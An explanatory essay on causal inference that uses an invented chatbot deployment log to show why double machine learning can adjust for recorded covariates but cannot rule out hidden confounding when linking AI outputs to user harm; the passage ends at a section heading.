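# Can double machine learning show that an AI system's link to a harm is not due to confounding?

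## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that run AI systems usually keep a deployment log, which stores the prompts people sent, the outputs the system returned, and any data the company holds about users and later events. Someone who searches a log for harm may find that one kind of output is associated with one kind of bad event. For example, conversations containing warm, affectionate replies might end in a mental-health crisis more often than conversations without them. Warm replies may push some users towards a crisis. Or the system may write warmly to people who are already in trouble and would have reached a crisis whatever it wrote.

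Confounding occurs when something else influences both the AI system's output and the harm, linking the two even if neither causes the other. The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing conversations that are alike in their recorded features. Double/debiased machine learning (DML) uses machine-learning predictions to adjust for many features at once, including text. The question is whether an analyst can use DML on a log of conversations to show that the remaining association is not due to confounding.

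Developers need such a finding before they retrain a system to write differently, and legislators need it before they restrict one. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures in 2026, 16 of them signed into law. Some companies also have a legal reason to want such a finding. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident immediately after they establish a "causal link" to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after they learn of the incident. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which the July 2026 amendments did not change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But those amendments, published on EUR-Lex, delay the rules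 on which systems count as high-risk until December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

### A log in which warm replies do nothing

Suppose a chatbot's warm replies have no effect on later crises. In an invented set of 10,000 conversations, 8,000 open with an ordinary prompt about recipes or homework. The chatbot replies warmly to 10% of these, and 1% of the 8,000 end in a crisis. Another 1,000 open with mild distress. The chatbot replies warmly to 50% of these, and 2% of the 1,000 end in a crisis. The remaining 1,000 open with acute distress. The chatbot replies warmly to 90% of these, and 18% of the 1,000 end in a crisis. Within each group, the crisis rate is the same whether or not the reply was warm.

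| Opening prompt | Warm replies | Crises after a warm reply | Other replies | Crises after another reply | Crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 72 | 1% either way |
| Mild distress | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 | 2% either way |
| Acute distress | 900 | 162 | 100 | 18 | 18% either way |
| All | 2,200 | 180 | 7,800 | 100 | 8.2% warm, 1.3% other |

In the bottom row, crises follow 8.2% of warm replies and 1.3% of the others, a raw gap of 6.9 percentage points. The entire gap exists because the chatbot was warm more often to acutely distressed users, who received 41% of the warm replies and about 1% of the rest.

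Now suppose the analyst adjusts for the topic of each conversation, which the log records as ordinary or distress. The log doesn't record how acute the distress was, though the chatbot could react to acuity because the user's wording conveyed it. Among ordinary conversations there is no gap. Among the 2,000 distress conversations, 172 of the 1,400 with a warm reply end in a crisis, or 12.3%, against 28 of the 600 without one, or 4.7%. That gap of 7.6 points is wider than the raw gap, but distress conversations make up only a fifth of the log, so the average over all conversations is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 7.6, or 1.5 points. Adjusting for topic has removed more than three quarters of the raw gap, and all of what remains is spurious. An analyst who also had acuity would compare conversations within each of the upper three rows of the table and find a gap of zero in each.

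Confounding of this kind can reverse the sign of an effect. If warm replies instead cut the crisis rate among acutely distressed users from 18% to 12%, and the rest of the example stays the same, the true average effect is a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. Warm replies still look harmful, by 4.4 points in the raw comparison and by about 0.8 points in the comparison adjusted for topic. A developer who trusted either comparison would remove a feature that was preventing crises.

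The same thing happens in less emotional settings. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that sends each user query to one of several language models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged outcomes can make that model look worse only because its queries were harder.

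### Exposure, outcome, covariates and confounders

The exposure, A, is the feature of the AI system's output or use whose link to harm we are studying. In the example, A = 1 if a conversation has a warm reply and A = 0 if it does not. The harm outcome, Y, is the measured bad event or score that may follow, which in the example is a crisis.

Covariates, X, are variables that the log recorded before the exposure and that the analyst adjusts for, such as prompt content, user traits, time and model version. The timing matters because a user's next message, which comes after the reply, may be part of how the reply causes harm, so adjusting for it can remove part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate. In the invented log, X is just the topic label.

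A confounder influences both the exposure and the harm. Topic is one, because the chatbot is warmer when the topic is distress, and crises are also more common in those conversations. The log records topic, so the analysis can adjust for it. Acuity is a confounder that the log does not record, and an unrecorded confounder is usually written U.

### What would have happened otherwise

When we say that a warm reply caused a crisis, we are comparing what happened with what would have happened without that reply. Each conversation has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with a warm reply and Y(0) without one. The effect of warmth on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). The average of this effect over all conversations is the average treatment effect (ATE), written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for an average. In the invented log, Y(1) equals Y(0) in every conversation, so the ATE is zero.

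The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) similarly treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

The log records Y(1) for conversations with a warm reply and Y(0) for the others, but never both for the same conversation. An analyst therefore relies on two assumptions to estimate the ATE from the log.

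Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among cases with equal covariates, the exposure is unrelated to what would have happened with or without it. In symbols, (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Overlap is the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being. In symbols, 0 < π(X) < 1, where π(X) is the propensity, the probability of exposure given the covariates.

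With both in hand the argument is short:

E[Y(1) | X] = E[Y(1) | A = 1, X] = E[Y | A = 1, X]

Unconfoundedness gives the equality on the left: conversations that got a warm reply are, at equal covariates, a fair sample of all conversations. The equality on the right holds because a conversation that got a warm reply displays its warm-reply outcome. Overlap guarantees that there are such conversations to average, whatever the value of X. The same steps work for Y(0). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the covariates gives

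ATE = E[ E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X) ]

An analyst can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the log, and this calculation produced the 1.5 points above. (Averaging over only the conversations that had a warm reply would instead target the effect on the treated, or ATT. Since 1,400 of those 2,200 conversations were about distress, the adjusted gap would then be 4.8 points. The true ATT is also zero.) When unconfoundedness fails, the right-hand side still describes the log correctly, but it is not a causal effect.

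This condition fails in the example if we adjust only for topic. Among distress conversations, 900 of the 1,400 with a warm reply were acute, compared with 100 of the 600 without one. If the chatbot had withheld every warm reply, the crisis rate would still have been 12.3% in the first group and 4.7% in the second. Adjusting for acuity as well as topic makes the groups comparable.

Overlap holds here because the chatbot is warm in 10% of ordinary conversations and 70% of distress conversations. It would fail if the chatbot answered every acutely distressed user warmly. An analyst whose log recorded acuity would then have no acute conversations without a warm reply for comparison, and could not estimate the effect of warmth on the users who matter most. Recording more of what influenced the system's responses makes unconfoundedness more believable, but it also makes it more likely that some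 kinds of case always got the same response.

### Why the log cannot settle it

An analyst can check the log for failures of overlap by looking for kinds of conversation that are always or never exposed, but can't check it for failures of unconfoundedness. We can see why by imagining a different chatbot whose warm replies really do harm people. Its distressed users are all alike. It answers a random 70% of them warmly, and a warm reply raises their risk of a crisis from 4.7% to 12.3%. Apart from chance variation, a log of 2,000 such conversations would show 172 crises after 1,400 warm replies and 28 after the 600 others.

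Those counts are the same as the harmless chatbot's, so the two logs are identical. Yet the ATE is 1.5 points for one chatbot and zero for the other. No method can distinguish the two chatbots from the log alone, because it would return the same output for both.

Frauen and colleagues frame this as a question of identifiability, which is whether the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for the effect. They distinguish it from estimation, which is getting close to that value with a finite amount of complicated data. Their example is a language model that grades other models' answers and is biased towards long ones. They point out that without unbiased human grades for comparison, collecting more graded answers only makes the biased estimate more precise. They also treat it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust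 for confounding in the router case. This should concern anyone working on user harm, where the relevant causes include a person's life outside the conversation.

### Three claims a certificate could make

A certificate saying that the link between warm replies and crises is not due to confounding would have to make three separate claims:

1. The noise claim: the adjusted association is not sampling noise, so a fresh batch of conversations from the same system would show it again.
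2. The recorded-covariates claim: differences in the recorded covariates do not explain the association.
3. The hidden-confounder claim: nothing unrecorded explains it either.

Only the three together say that the association is not an artefact of confounding. (Even then it might have some other fault behind it, such as crises that the log mislabels.)

In the invented log, the noise claim is true because a standard 95% confidence interval around the topic-adjusted gap of 1.5 points runs from about 0.8 to 2.3, well above zero. The recorded-covariates claim is also true, because topic is the only recorded covariate and the analyst compared conversations on the same topic. The hidden-confounder claim is false, so the certificate fails. A bigger log would make the spurious effect look better established. With 100,000 conversations and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.3 and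 1.8 points.

DML addresses the noise claim and the recorded-covariates claim. The recorded-covariates claim is harder to support than the example suggests, because real covariates include whole conversations, and an analyst who adjusts for them with too simple a formula will leave some of the recorded confounding in place. Better prediction helps with that problem but not with the hidden-confounder claim, which for this purpose is the same as unconfoundedness. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) write in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that DML, like any other estimation framework, "cannot replace careful reasoning" about identifying assumptions, and is useful only once the analyst has defined the target and understood what links the data to it. Support for the hidden-confounder claim has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system chose its replies,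 an experiment, or an argument that any hidden confounder would need to be implausibly strong.

The three claims are easy to confuse. The statement "The association persists after adjustment for prompt content, user traits and model version" makes only the noise claim and the recorded-covariates claim, but a hurried reader will think it makes all three.

Some decisions don't have to wait for all three. Under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report. If someone has died, the European Commission's text requires the provider to report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days at most. A provider that has found a solid adjusted association but has not addressed hidden confounders has not established a causal link. Whether a link is reasonably likely depends on how plausible the rival explanation is, and for warm replies and acute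 distress it is very plausible.

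## How the estimators work and what they guarantee

To find out whether warm replies and crises still go together after adjustment, an analyst can start with the expected conditional covariance, E[Cov(A,Y|X)], because its DML formula is short. It is the covariance of exposure and harm among conversations with equal covariates, averaged over the covariates. It is zero if warm replies and crises are unrelated among similar conversations, and positive if, on the whole, crises follow warm replies more often than other replies in such conversations. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) use it as their example of a causal estimand in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*.

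The formula needs two nuisance functions. One is the propensity, π(X). The other is m(X) = E[Y|X], the crisis rate among all conversations with covariates X, warm or not. In the invented log, with topic as the only covariate, π is 0.1 for ordinary conversations and 0.7 for distress conversations, while m is 0.01 and 0.10. The efficient influence function is then

(A − π(X)) (Y − m(X)) − E[Cov(A,Y|X)]

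The exposure residual, A − π(X), measures how far a reply departs from the norm for its kind of conversation. The harm residual, Y − m(X), does the same for the crisis. Among the 2,000 distress conversations, the residuals and their products are:

| Distress conversations | Number | A − π | Y − m | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply, crisis | 172 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Warm reply, no crisis | 1,228 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
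| Other reply, crisis | 28 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.63 |
| Other reply, no crisis | 572 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 32 over all 2,000 conversations. They add up to zero over the 8,000 ordinary conversations, because the crisis rate there is 1% either way. Dividing 32 by 10,000 gives an expected conditional covariance of 0.0032.

Statisticians call the formula efficient because it gives each conversation's contribution to the most precise regular estimator. Regular estimators are, roughly, those whose behaviour doesn't jump when the population changes very slightly. In a large log, no regular estimator can have a variance below the formula's variance divided by the number of conversations, unless the analyst knows more about the population.

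### From the formula to an estimate

With topic as the only covariate, the analyst can read π and m off a table. In a real log, X includes the whole prompt, and the analyst has to predict both with machine learning. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, set out the general procedure. For the covariance it goes like this:

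1. Split the conversations at random into equal parts, say five.
2. Hold out one part. On the other four, fit one model that predicts warm replies from the covariates and another that predicts crises from the covariates.
3. Apply both models to the held-out conversations, and subtract the predictions from what happened to get the two residuals.
4. Repeat until every part has been the held-out part once.
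5. Multiply the two residuals of each conversation and average the products over the log.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the products by the square root of the number of conversations. This is the standard error, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Steps 1 to 4 are cross-fitting. In the invented log, the products have a standard deviation of 0.059, so the standard error is 0.0006 and the interval runs from about 0.0020 to 0.0044.

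The random split adds noise, so two analysts with the same data and different splits can get different estimates. This noise becomes negligible as the log grows very large. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with new splits (they use 100 in their examples), reporting the mean or median estimate, and widening the standard error to reflect how much the estimates vary across splits.

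### Why the two prediction errors multiply

Write π̂ and m̂ for the models' predictions. The exposure residual that the analyst computes is A − π̂, which equals the true residual A − π plus the prediction error π − π̂. The harm residual splits the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms. The product of the true residuals averages to the covariance we want. The two terms that pair a true residual with a prediction error average to zero, because a true residual averages to zero among conversations with equal covariates, and the prediction error is the same for all of them. Only the product of the two errors remains:

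average of the estimate = E[Cov(A,Y|X)] + E[(π − π̂)(m − m̂)]

So the bias is the average product of the two nuisance models' errors. If either model is perfect, the bias is zero, however bad the other is. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is small, because it averages the product of two small errors.

The obvious alternative is the plug-in estimate. The expected conditional covariance also equals E[AY] − E[π(X)m(X)], so the plug-in estimate is the average of A times Y over the log, minus the average of π̂ times m̂. Its error includes the average of m times the error in π̂, and the average of π times the error in m̂. Neither term is multiplied by another small error, so the errors in π̂ and m̂ affect the estimate at nearly full size.

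Analysts usually regularise machine-learning models to reduce noise, which also pulls the predictions towards the overall average. Suppose this moves both models' predictions a fifth of the way from the true values to the averages for the whole log, 22% for warm replies and 2.8% for crises. The predicted propensities are then 12.4% and 60.4% instead of 10% and 70%, and the predicted crisis rates are 1.36% and 8.56% instead of 1% and 10%. The plug-in estimate is 0.0063, almost double the correct 0.0032, while the residual-product estimate is 0.0035.

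Both estimates err toward the unadjusted covariance of 0.0118, because a model with shrunken predictions adjusts for only part of the difference between topics. The plug-in estimate leaves in 36% of the confounding by topic, and the residual product leaves in 4%, which is a fifth squared. Regularised models are likely to err in this direction because they leave in some of the recorded confounding, which then looks like a leftover association.

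This insensitivity is called orthogonality. If the analyst moves π̂ and m̂ a small distance r away from the truth, the average of the residual product changes in proportion to r², so its derivative at the truth is zero, whereas the plug-in estimate changes in proportion to r. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, call the property Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1959. They simulate what happens without it. They use a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to learn how the covariates affect the outcome, subtract that prediction from the outcome, and regress the remainder on the exposure itself rather than on its residual. The true function is smooth and depends on few variables, which ought to suit the method, but the estimates still cluster well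 to one side of the true value. The estimates centre on the true value when the exposure residual replaces the exposure on the same simulated data.

None of this makes the bias small in any given log. The average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square errors (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). If the predicted propensities are typically off by 0.1 and the predicted crisis rates by 0.02, the bias could be as large as 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. These would not be useless models. Predicting the overall average for every conversation would give errors of 0.24 and 0.036. Yet a bias of 0.002 is almost two thirds of the estimate and more than three standard errors. With a bias that large, a nominal 95% interval would contain the right value only about 7% of the time. (The plug-in estimate could be off by 0.013 with the same two models.)

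The bias reaches 0.002 only if the two models err in the same conversations and in matching proportions. If their errors are unrelated, the products of those errors largely cancel. I would not count on this in a chat log, though, because wording that makes the propensity hard to predict will often make the crisis risk hard to predict too.

### Why the predictions must come from other conversations

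The two mixed terms above depend on cross-fitting to cancel. If an analyst fits the crisis model on the same conversations that go into the average, each conversation's prediction partly reflects its own outcome. The prediction error then varies with the true residual, and their product no longer averages to zero.

In their 2016 paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example to show how much bias overfitting can cause. They take a model that is almost perfect, except that each prediction moves a small fraction of the way towards the observed outcome. The fraction shrinks as the sample size N grows, at a rate of N^(−1/2+ε), where ε is a small positive number. The model's predictions are excellent by the usual standards, but the resulting bias, measured in standard errors, grows like N^ε.

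In the invented log with ε = 1/4, the fraction is 10% at 10,000 conversations. Every harm residual is therefore 10% too small, as is the covariance, and the bias is about half a standard error. At a million conversations the fraction falls to 3%, but the standard error falls faster, so the bias grows to 1.7 standard errors and the interval becomes less trustworthy with more data. Cross-fitting removes this bias because it predicts each conversation's outcome with a model fitted to other conversations.

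### The partially linear coefficient

A covariance of 0.0032 is hard to interpret, since it isn't in percentage points. The usual remedy is the partially linear model,

Y = θA + g(X) + U

where g can be any function of the covariates and the error U averages to zero given A and X. As Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, derive, the model determines θ as a ratio. In the notation used here,

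θ = E[(A − π(X))(Y − m(X))] / E[(A − π(X))²]

The numerator of θ is the expected conditional covariance. The denominator is the part of the exposure's variance that the covariates do not predict. For a yes-or-no exposure, the denominator equals the average of π(1 − π). The value of π(1 − π) is 0.09 for ordinary conversations and 0.21 for distress conversations, and it averages 0.114 over the log. So θ = 0.0032/0.114, or 2.8 percentage points.

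Errors in the propensity model also affect the denominator. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to it, which lowers the coefficient from 2.8 to 2.6 points even if the crisis model is perfect.

The model assumes that warmth shifts the crisis rate by the same amount θ in every kind of conversation. That is false here, since the gap in crisis rates is zero for ordinary conversations and 7.6 points for distress. The ratio still gives a θ that is an average of the gaps, with weights proportional to π(1 − π), because the covariance within each kind of conversation equals π(1 − π) times the gap.

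### AIPW for average effects

The ATE and ATT need separate predictions for the two kinds of reply. Let μ₁(X) be the crisis rate among conversations with covariates X and a warm reply, and μ₀(X) the rate among those with another reply. The standard DML estimator is augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). For the ATE it averages the following quantity over the log:

μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X))

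The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the predicted gap. The other terms correct it using the residuals from the logged conversations. A conversation with a warm reply gets a large weight if warm replies are rare in conversations like it, because it represents many similar conversations without one.

The correction works even when the outcome predictions are useless, as long as the propensities are correct. If we set μ₁ and μ₀ to zero everywhere, the formula reduces to weighted counts of crises. The 8 crises after warm replies to ordinary prompts count 10 times each, and the 172 after warm replies in distress conversations count 1/0.7 times each. The total is 325.7, or 3.26% of the log. The same sum for the other replies gives 1.73%, so the gap is 1.5 points, which is the correct difference after adjusting for topic. If instead the outcome predictions are correct and the propensities are wrong, the residuals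 average to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call this property, that only one of the two has to be correct, double robustness.

For the ATT, the analyst keeps the conversations with a warm reply as they are and reweights the others by π/(1 − π) to resemble them. With p for the overall share of warm replies, the quantity to average is

A(Y − μ₀(X))/p − π(X)(1 − A)(Y − μ₀(X)) / ((1 − π(X))p)

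In the log, 180 of the 2,200 conversations with a warm reply (8.18%) end in a crisis. The reweighted comparison group has the equivalent of 73.3 crises per 2,200 conversations (3.33%). The difference is the 4.8 points reported above.

All these estimands combine the same two gaps, zero and 7.6 points. They differ in the weights:

| Estimand | Weight on ordinary | Weight on distress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
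| ATE | 80% | 20% | 1.5 points |
| Partially linear coefficient | 63% | 37% | 2.8 points |
| ATT | 36% | 64% | 4.8 points |

The ATE weights each topic by its share of all conversations, and the ATT by its share of the warm replies. The partially linear coefficient gives extra weight to topics where warm and other replies are both common, since π(1 − π) is largest at π = 0.5. Those topics carry the most information about the gap, but they may not be the ones a developer cares about. The ATT is the relevant number for a developer considering withdrawing warm replies, because only the conversations that now get them would change. The ATE is relevant for comparing a chatbot that is always warm with one that never is. If an analyst reports "the adjusted association" without naming the estimand, readers can't tell which number it is, and the numbers differ by a factor of three. All of them are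 spurious, because the log does not record acuity.

The bias of AIPW is again a product of errors, but with a division. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, give the formula for the average outcome if every case were exposed. Rearranged, it is

E[(π − π̂)(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/π̂]

A predicted propensity of 0.02 multiplies the product of errors by 50 and also increases noise. In the invented log, a crisis after a non-warm reply in a distress conversation adds a term of −3.1 to an average that comes to 0.015. If the chatbot were warm in 98% of distress conversations instead of 70%, that term would be about −48. Analysts often limit these effects by trimming extreme propensities, as Chernozhukov and colleagues did at 0.01 and 0.99 in their 2017 paper, though trimming can introduce bias.

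### What the theorem guarantees

The 2017 paper proves that AIPW with cross-fitting works for both the ATE and the ATT. Its conditions, slightly simplified, are:

- The observations are a random sample, independent of each other.
- Overlap holds with a margin. There is a fixed positive number such that every propensity, true and predicted, is at least that far from 0 and from 1.
- The outcome has no extremely heavy tails, and the covariates do not predict either the exposure or the outcome perfectly. A yes-or-no crisis outcome has no tails to worry about.
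- Both nuisance errors shrink to zero as the sample grows, and their product shrinks faster than 1/√N.

Under these conditions the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the estimand, with a standard error proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many conversations halve it. The 95% intervals cover the estimand close to 95% of the time in large samples, uniformly over all populations that satisfy the conditions. No regular estimator has a smaller variance in the limit.

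The condition on the product is the demanding one. It holds if each nuisance error shrinks faster than N^(−1/4). This rate is slow, since halving an error takes 16 times as much data, but it is hard to reach with many covariates. Bonvini and colleagues show that if the two nuisance functions are smooth functions of d covariates, both need roughly more than d/2 derivatives. If an analyst summarises each prompt as 100 numbers, both functions need more than 50 derivatives, which nobody has a reason to assume. The functions may be simple in some other way, for instance because only a few features of the prompt matter, but the analyst then relies on that simplicity and on a learner that exploits it. Ahrens and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf algorithms may not reach the required rates.

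The condition also allows one function to be hard to learn if the other is easy. At the extreme, if the analyst knows the propensities exactly, the outcome predictions only have to converge to the truth, at any speed. A developer can make the propensities known by randomising the exposure.

These conditions do not include unconfoundedness, because the theorem covers only the adjusted gaps and not their causal interpretation. The paper's own application estimates how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects household assets. The causal interpretation depends on an argument by the economists Poterba, Venti and Wise that people in the early years of these plans chose jobs for income and other features rather than for the plan. If so, eligibility is as good as random among people with the same income and related characteristics. DML's role is to let the analyst adjust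 for income without assuming a linear relationship.

### How much better an estimator could do

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in one important sense, no estimator can avoid the product-of-errors bias. They suppose that an analyst has black-box predictions of π and m and knows only how large the errors might be, not whether the true functions are smooth or depend on few features. They call this setting structure-agnostic. It describes machine learning on text fairly well, since the models often predict accurately for reasons nobody can state mathematically.

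Let r and s be the mean squared errors of the two predictions. For any estimator of the expected conditional covariance, there is a population consistent with those errors in which its mean squared error is at least of the order of

r × s + 1/n

The proof constructs populations with different covariances that fit the supplied predictions equally well and produce data too similar to tell apart. The residual-product estimator attains this bound up to a constant, whereas the guarantee for the plug-in estimate includes r and s as additional terms. With errors of 0.1 and 0.02, the square root of r × s is again 0.002. So no other method could guarantee a much smaller bias in the example from the same information.

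Better guarantees require further assumptions. Bonvini and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the average outcome under exposure, then add smoothness conditions on certain regressions that take the two predictions as inputs. Under these conditions, the bias term can fall from the product of the two errors to the square of the smaller one. With errors of 0.1 and 0.02, it would fall from 0.002 to 0.0004, up to constants. Their estimator can also give valid intervals when one of the predictions never converges to the truth, provided the other converges fast enough.

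Hu and Simchi-Levi obtain a sharper limit for the partially linear coefficient by dividing each model's error into two parts. The approximation error, a, is what would remain with unlimited data because the class of models doesn't contain the truth. The stochastic error, s, comes from having finite data. With subscripts for the propensity and outcome models, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of the order of 1/√n plus

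a_μ a_π + min{ a_π s_μ + s_π² , a_μ s_π + s_μ² }

The usual DML guarantee uses (a_μ + s_μ)(a_π + s_π) instead of this expression. Suppose the propensity model has no approximation error and a stochastic error of 0.01, while both of the outcome model's errors are 0.1. The usual guarantee gives 0.002 and the sharp limit gives 0.0001. The usual guarantee can therefore overstate how hard the problem is. Hu and Simchi-Levi conclude that analysts should choose the two models jointly to estimate the coefficient well, instead of picking the best predictor for each task.

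The accuracy an estimator can achieve also depends on the distribution of the treatment noise, A − π(X), as Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) show for the partially linear model in *It's Hard to Be Normal*. For a yes-or-no exposure, no structure-agnostic estimator improves on the rate of DML, and the same is essentially true if the noise is normally distributed. If the noise is independent of the covariates and not normal, DML is suboptimal. Their alternative uses the cumulants of the noise, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. When the fourth cumulant is not zero, nuisance errors of size 0.1 contribute an error of order 0.1³ = 0.001 to their estimator, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 for DML.

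This does not help when the log classifies each reply as either warm or not. An analyst who scored warmth on a continuous scale might benefit, but independence would require the score's deviations from its prediction to have the same distribution for every kind of prompt. That is unlikely for a chatbot that answers recipe questions in a uniform tone but varies its tone widely with distressed users.

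### What an analyst can test

Because the guarantees depend on the product of the errors being small enough, it would be useful to test that condition. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, show that without further assumptions, a test can give evidence that the condition fails but not that it holds. They build a second-order estimator, which compares pairs of observations to estimate part of the bias and remove it. For the expected conditional covariance, neither this estimator nor DML is always better. A large correction is still evidence that the product condition fails. A small correction gives no information about whether the condition holds, because the bias may lie in a part that the correction does not reach.

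This weakens a certificate's claim that differences in the recorded covariates do not explain the association. A narrow interval above zero shows this only if the models have learned those differences well enough. The analyst can sometimes refute that condition but can never confirm it from the log alone.

An analyst could instead skip estimation and test directly whether warm replies and crises are independent given the covariates. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this is impossible in general. Call a test valid at the 5% level if it wrongly reports conditional dependence at most 5% of the time in every population where conditional independence holds. When the covariates are continuous, any such test has no power against any alternative, because it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time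 in every population where conditional dependence exists.

The proof starts with a population in which exposure and harm are dependent given a covariate, such as a number with infinitely many digits. It then replaces the digits far down the number's expansion with digits that encode the exposure. This barely changes the covariate, so the test must give nearly the same results. But anyone who knows the new covariate exactly also knows the exposure, so the exposure adds no information about the harm, and the two are now conditionally independent. A test that detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time would also report dependence more than 5% of the time here, where there is none, so it would not be valid.

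The theorem doesn't apply if the covariate is a topic label with two values, and the analyst can then test within each topic. It also doesn't apply if the analyst knows the distribution of the exposure given the covariates, as in an experiment. Prompts are discrete too, but almost every one is unique, so an analyst of a real log can rarely compare conversations with equal covariates and faces much the same difficulty as with continuous covariates.

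Shah and Peters get around this problem by considering only populations where regression works well. Their generalised covariance measure is the average residual product divided by its standard error, and it equals 5.4 in the invented log. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which DML also requires, and some milder conditions hold. Unlike DML, which uses sample splitting, they usually recommend fitting the regressions on the full data when the aim is to test for independence, because this tends to keep the false alarm rate closer to its nominal level. The contrived overfitting example above is consistent with this, since its bias was a fraction of the covariance and would vanish if the covariance were zero.

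Even a perfect estimate of the covariance can miss an association, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. For example, a log might cover two equally large groups of users. In the first, the chatbot is warm half the time, and crises follow 5.8% of warm replies and 4% of others. In the second, it is warm a tenth of the time, and crises follow 3% of warm replies and 8% of others. The covariances are 0.0045 and −0.0045, so their average is zero, and so is the partially linear coefficient. An analyst who looked only at the covariance would report no association. Yet if there is no confounding, warm replies harm the first group and protect the second, the ATE is a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, and the ATT is an increase of 0.7 points. Estimating the gap separately in each group would reveal both effects, provided the log records each user's group and the analyst thinks to look.

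## Hidden confounders and the bounds that can be put on them

The harmful chatbot and the harmless one in the invented example produced identical logs. Anyone can construct such a pair for any log, so this result does not depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

### Two worlds behind every log

The two chatbots differ only in their distress conversations. Half of the harmless chatbot's distressed users are acute, and 90% of those get a warm reply, so acute users with a warm reply make up 45% of its distress conversations. The table multiplies such shares by the crisis rates given earlier:

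| Distress conversations | Harmful chatbot | Harmless chatbot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply, crisis | 0.7 × 12.3% | 0.45 × 18% + 0.25 × 2% | 8.6% |
| Warm reply, no crisis | 0.7 × 87.7% | 0.45 × 82% + 0.25 × 98% | 61.4% |
| Other reply, crisis | 0.3 × 4.7% | 0.05 × 18% + 0.25 × 2% | 1.4% |
| Other reply, no crisis | 0.3 × 95.3% | 0.05 × 82% + 0.25 × 98% | 28.6% |

The two chatbots have the same share in every row, so any log of topics, replies and crises is equally probable under either.

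The general proof takes any joint distribution of X, A and Y and builds two worlds that produce it.

1. In the causal world, draw X as in the log. Draw Y(1) from the outcomes that the log shows after exposure at that X, and Y(0) from the outcomes it shows without exposure. Then draw A with probability π(X), ignoring Y(1) and Y(0), and record the matching outcome. Unconfoundedness holds by construction, and the ATE equals the adjusted gap.
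2. In the null world, draw X, A and Y together as in the log, and set Y(1) = Y(0) = Y. The exposure changes nothing for anyone, so the ATE is zero.

Both worlds produce the distribution we started from, so no procedure that uses only the log can estimate the ATE correctly in both, unless the adjusted gap is zero.

The null world lets the exposure depend on each person's potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which is formally allowed even if it looks like a trick. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) points out that this pair always qualifies formally as a hidden confounder. The null world matters in practice if some real variable, such as acuity, confounds the link in the same way.

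The ATE could also be something other than zero or the adjusted gap. The log doesn't record what would have happened in the 7,800 conversations without a warm reply if they had received one, or in the other 2,200 if they had not. The ATE would be lowest, at −21.2 percentage points, if none of the 7,800 would have had a crisis with a warm reply and all of the 2,200 would have had one without it. It would be highest, at +78.8 points, if the reverse were true. These are the "no assumptions" bounds of the economist Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are always 100 points wide and include zero.

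The proof applies to a log without further structure. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) derives testable signs of hidden confounding for data from several environments, which for a chatbot might be countries or customer groups. The test sometimes needs many environments, and it performed worse as the researchers adjusted for more recorded confounders, which is discouraging for logs of text.

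### What more data does

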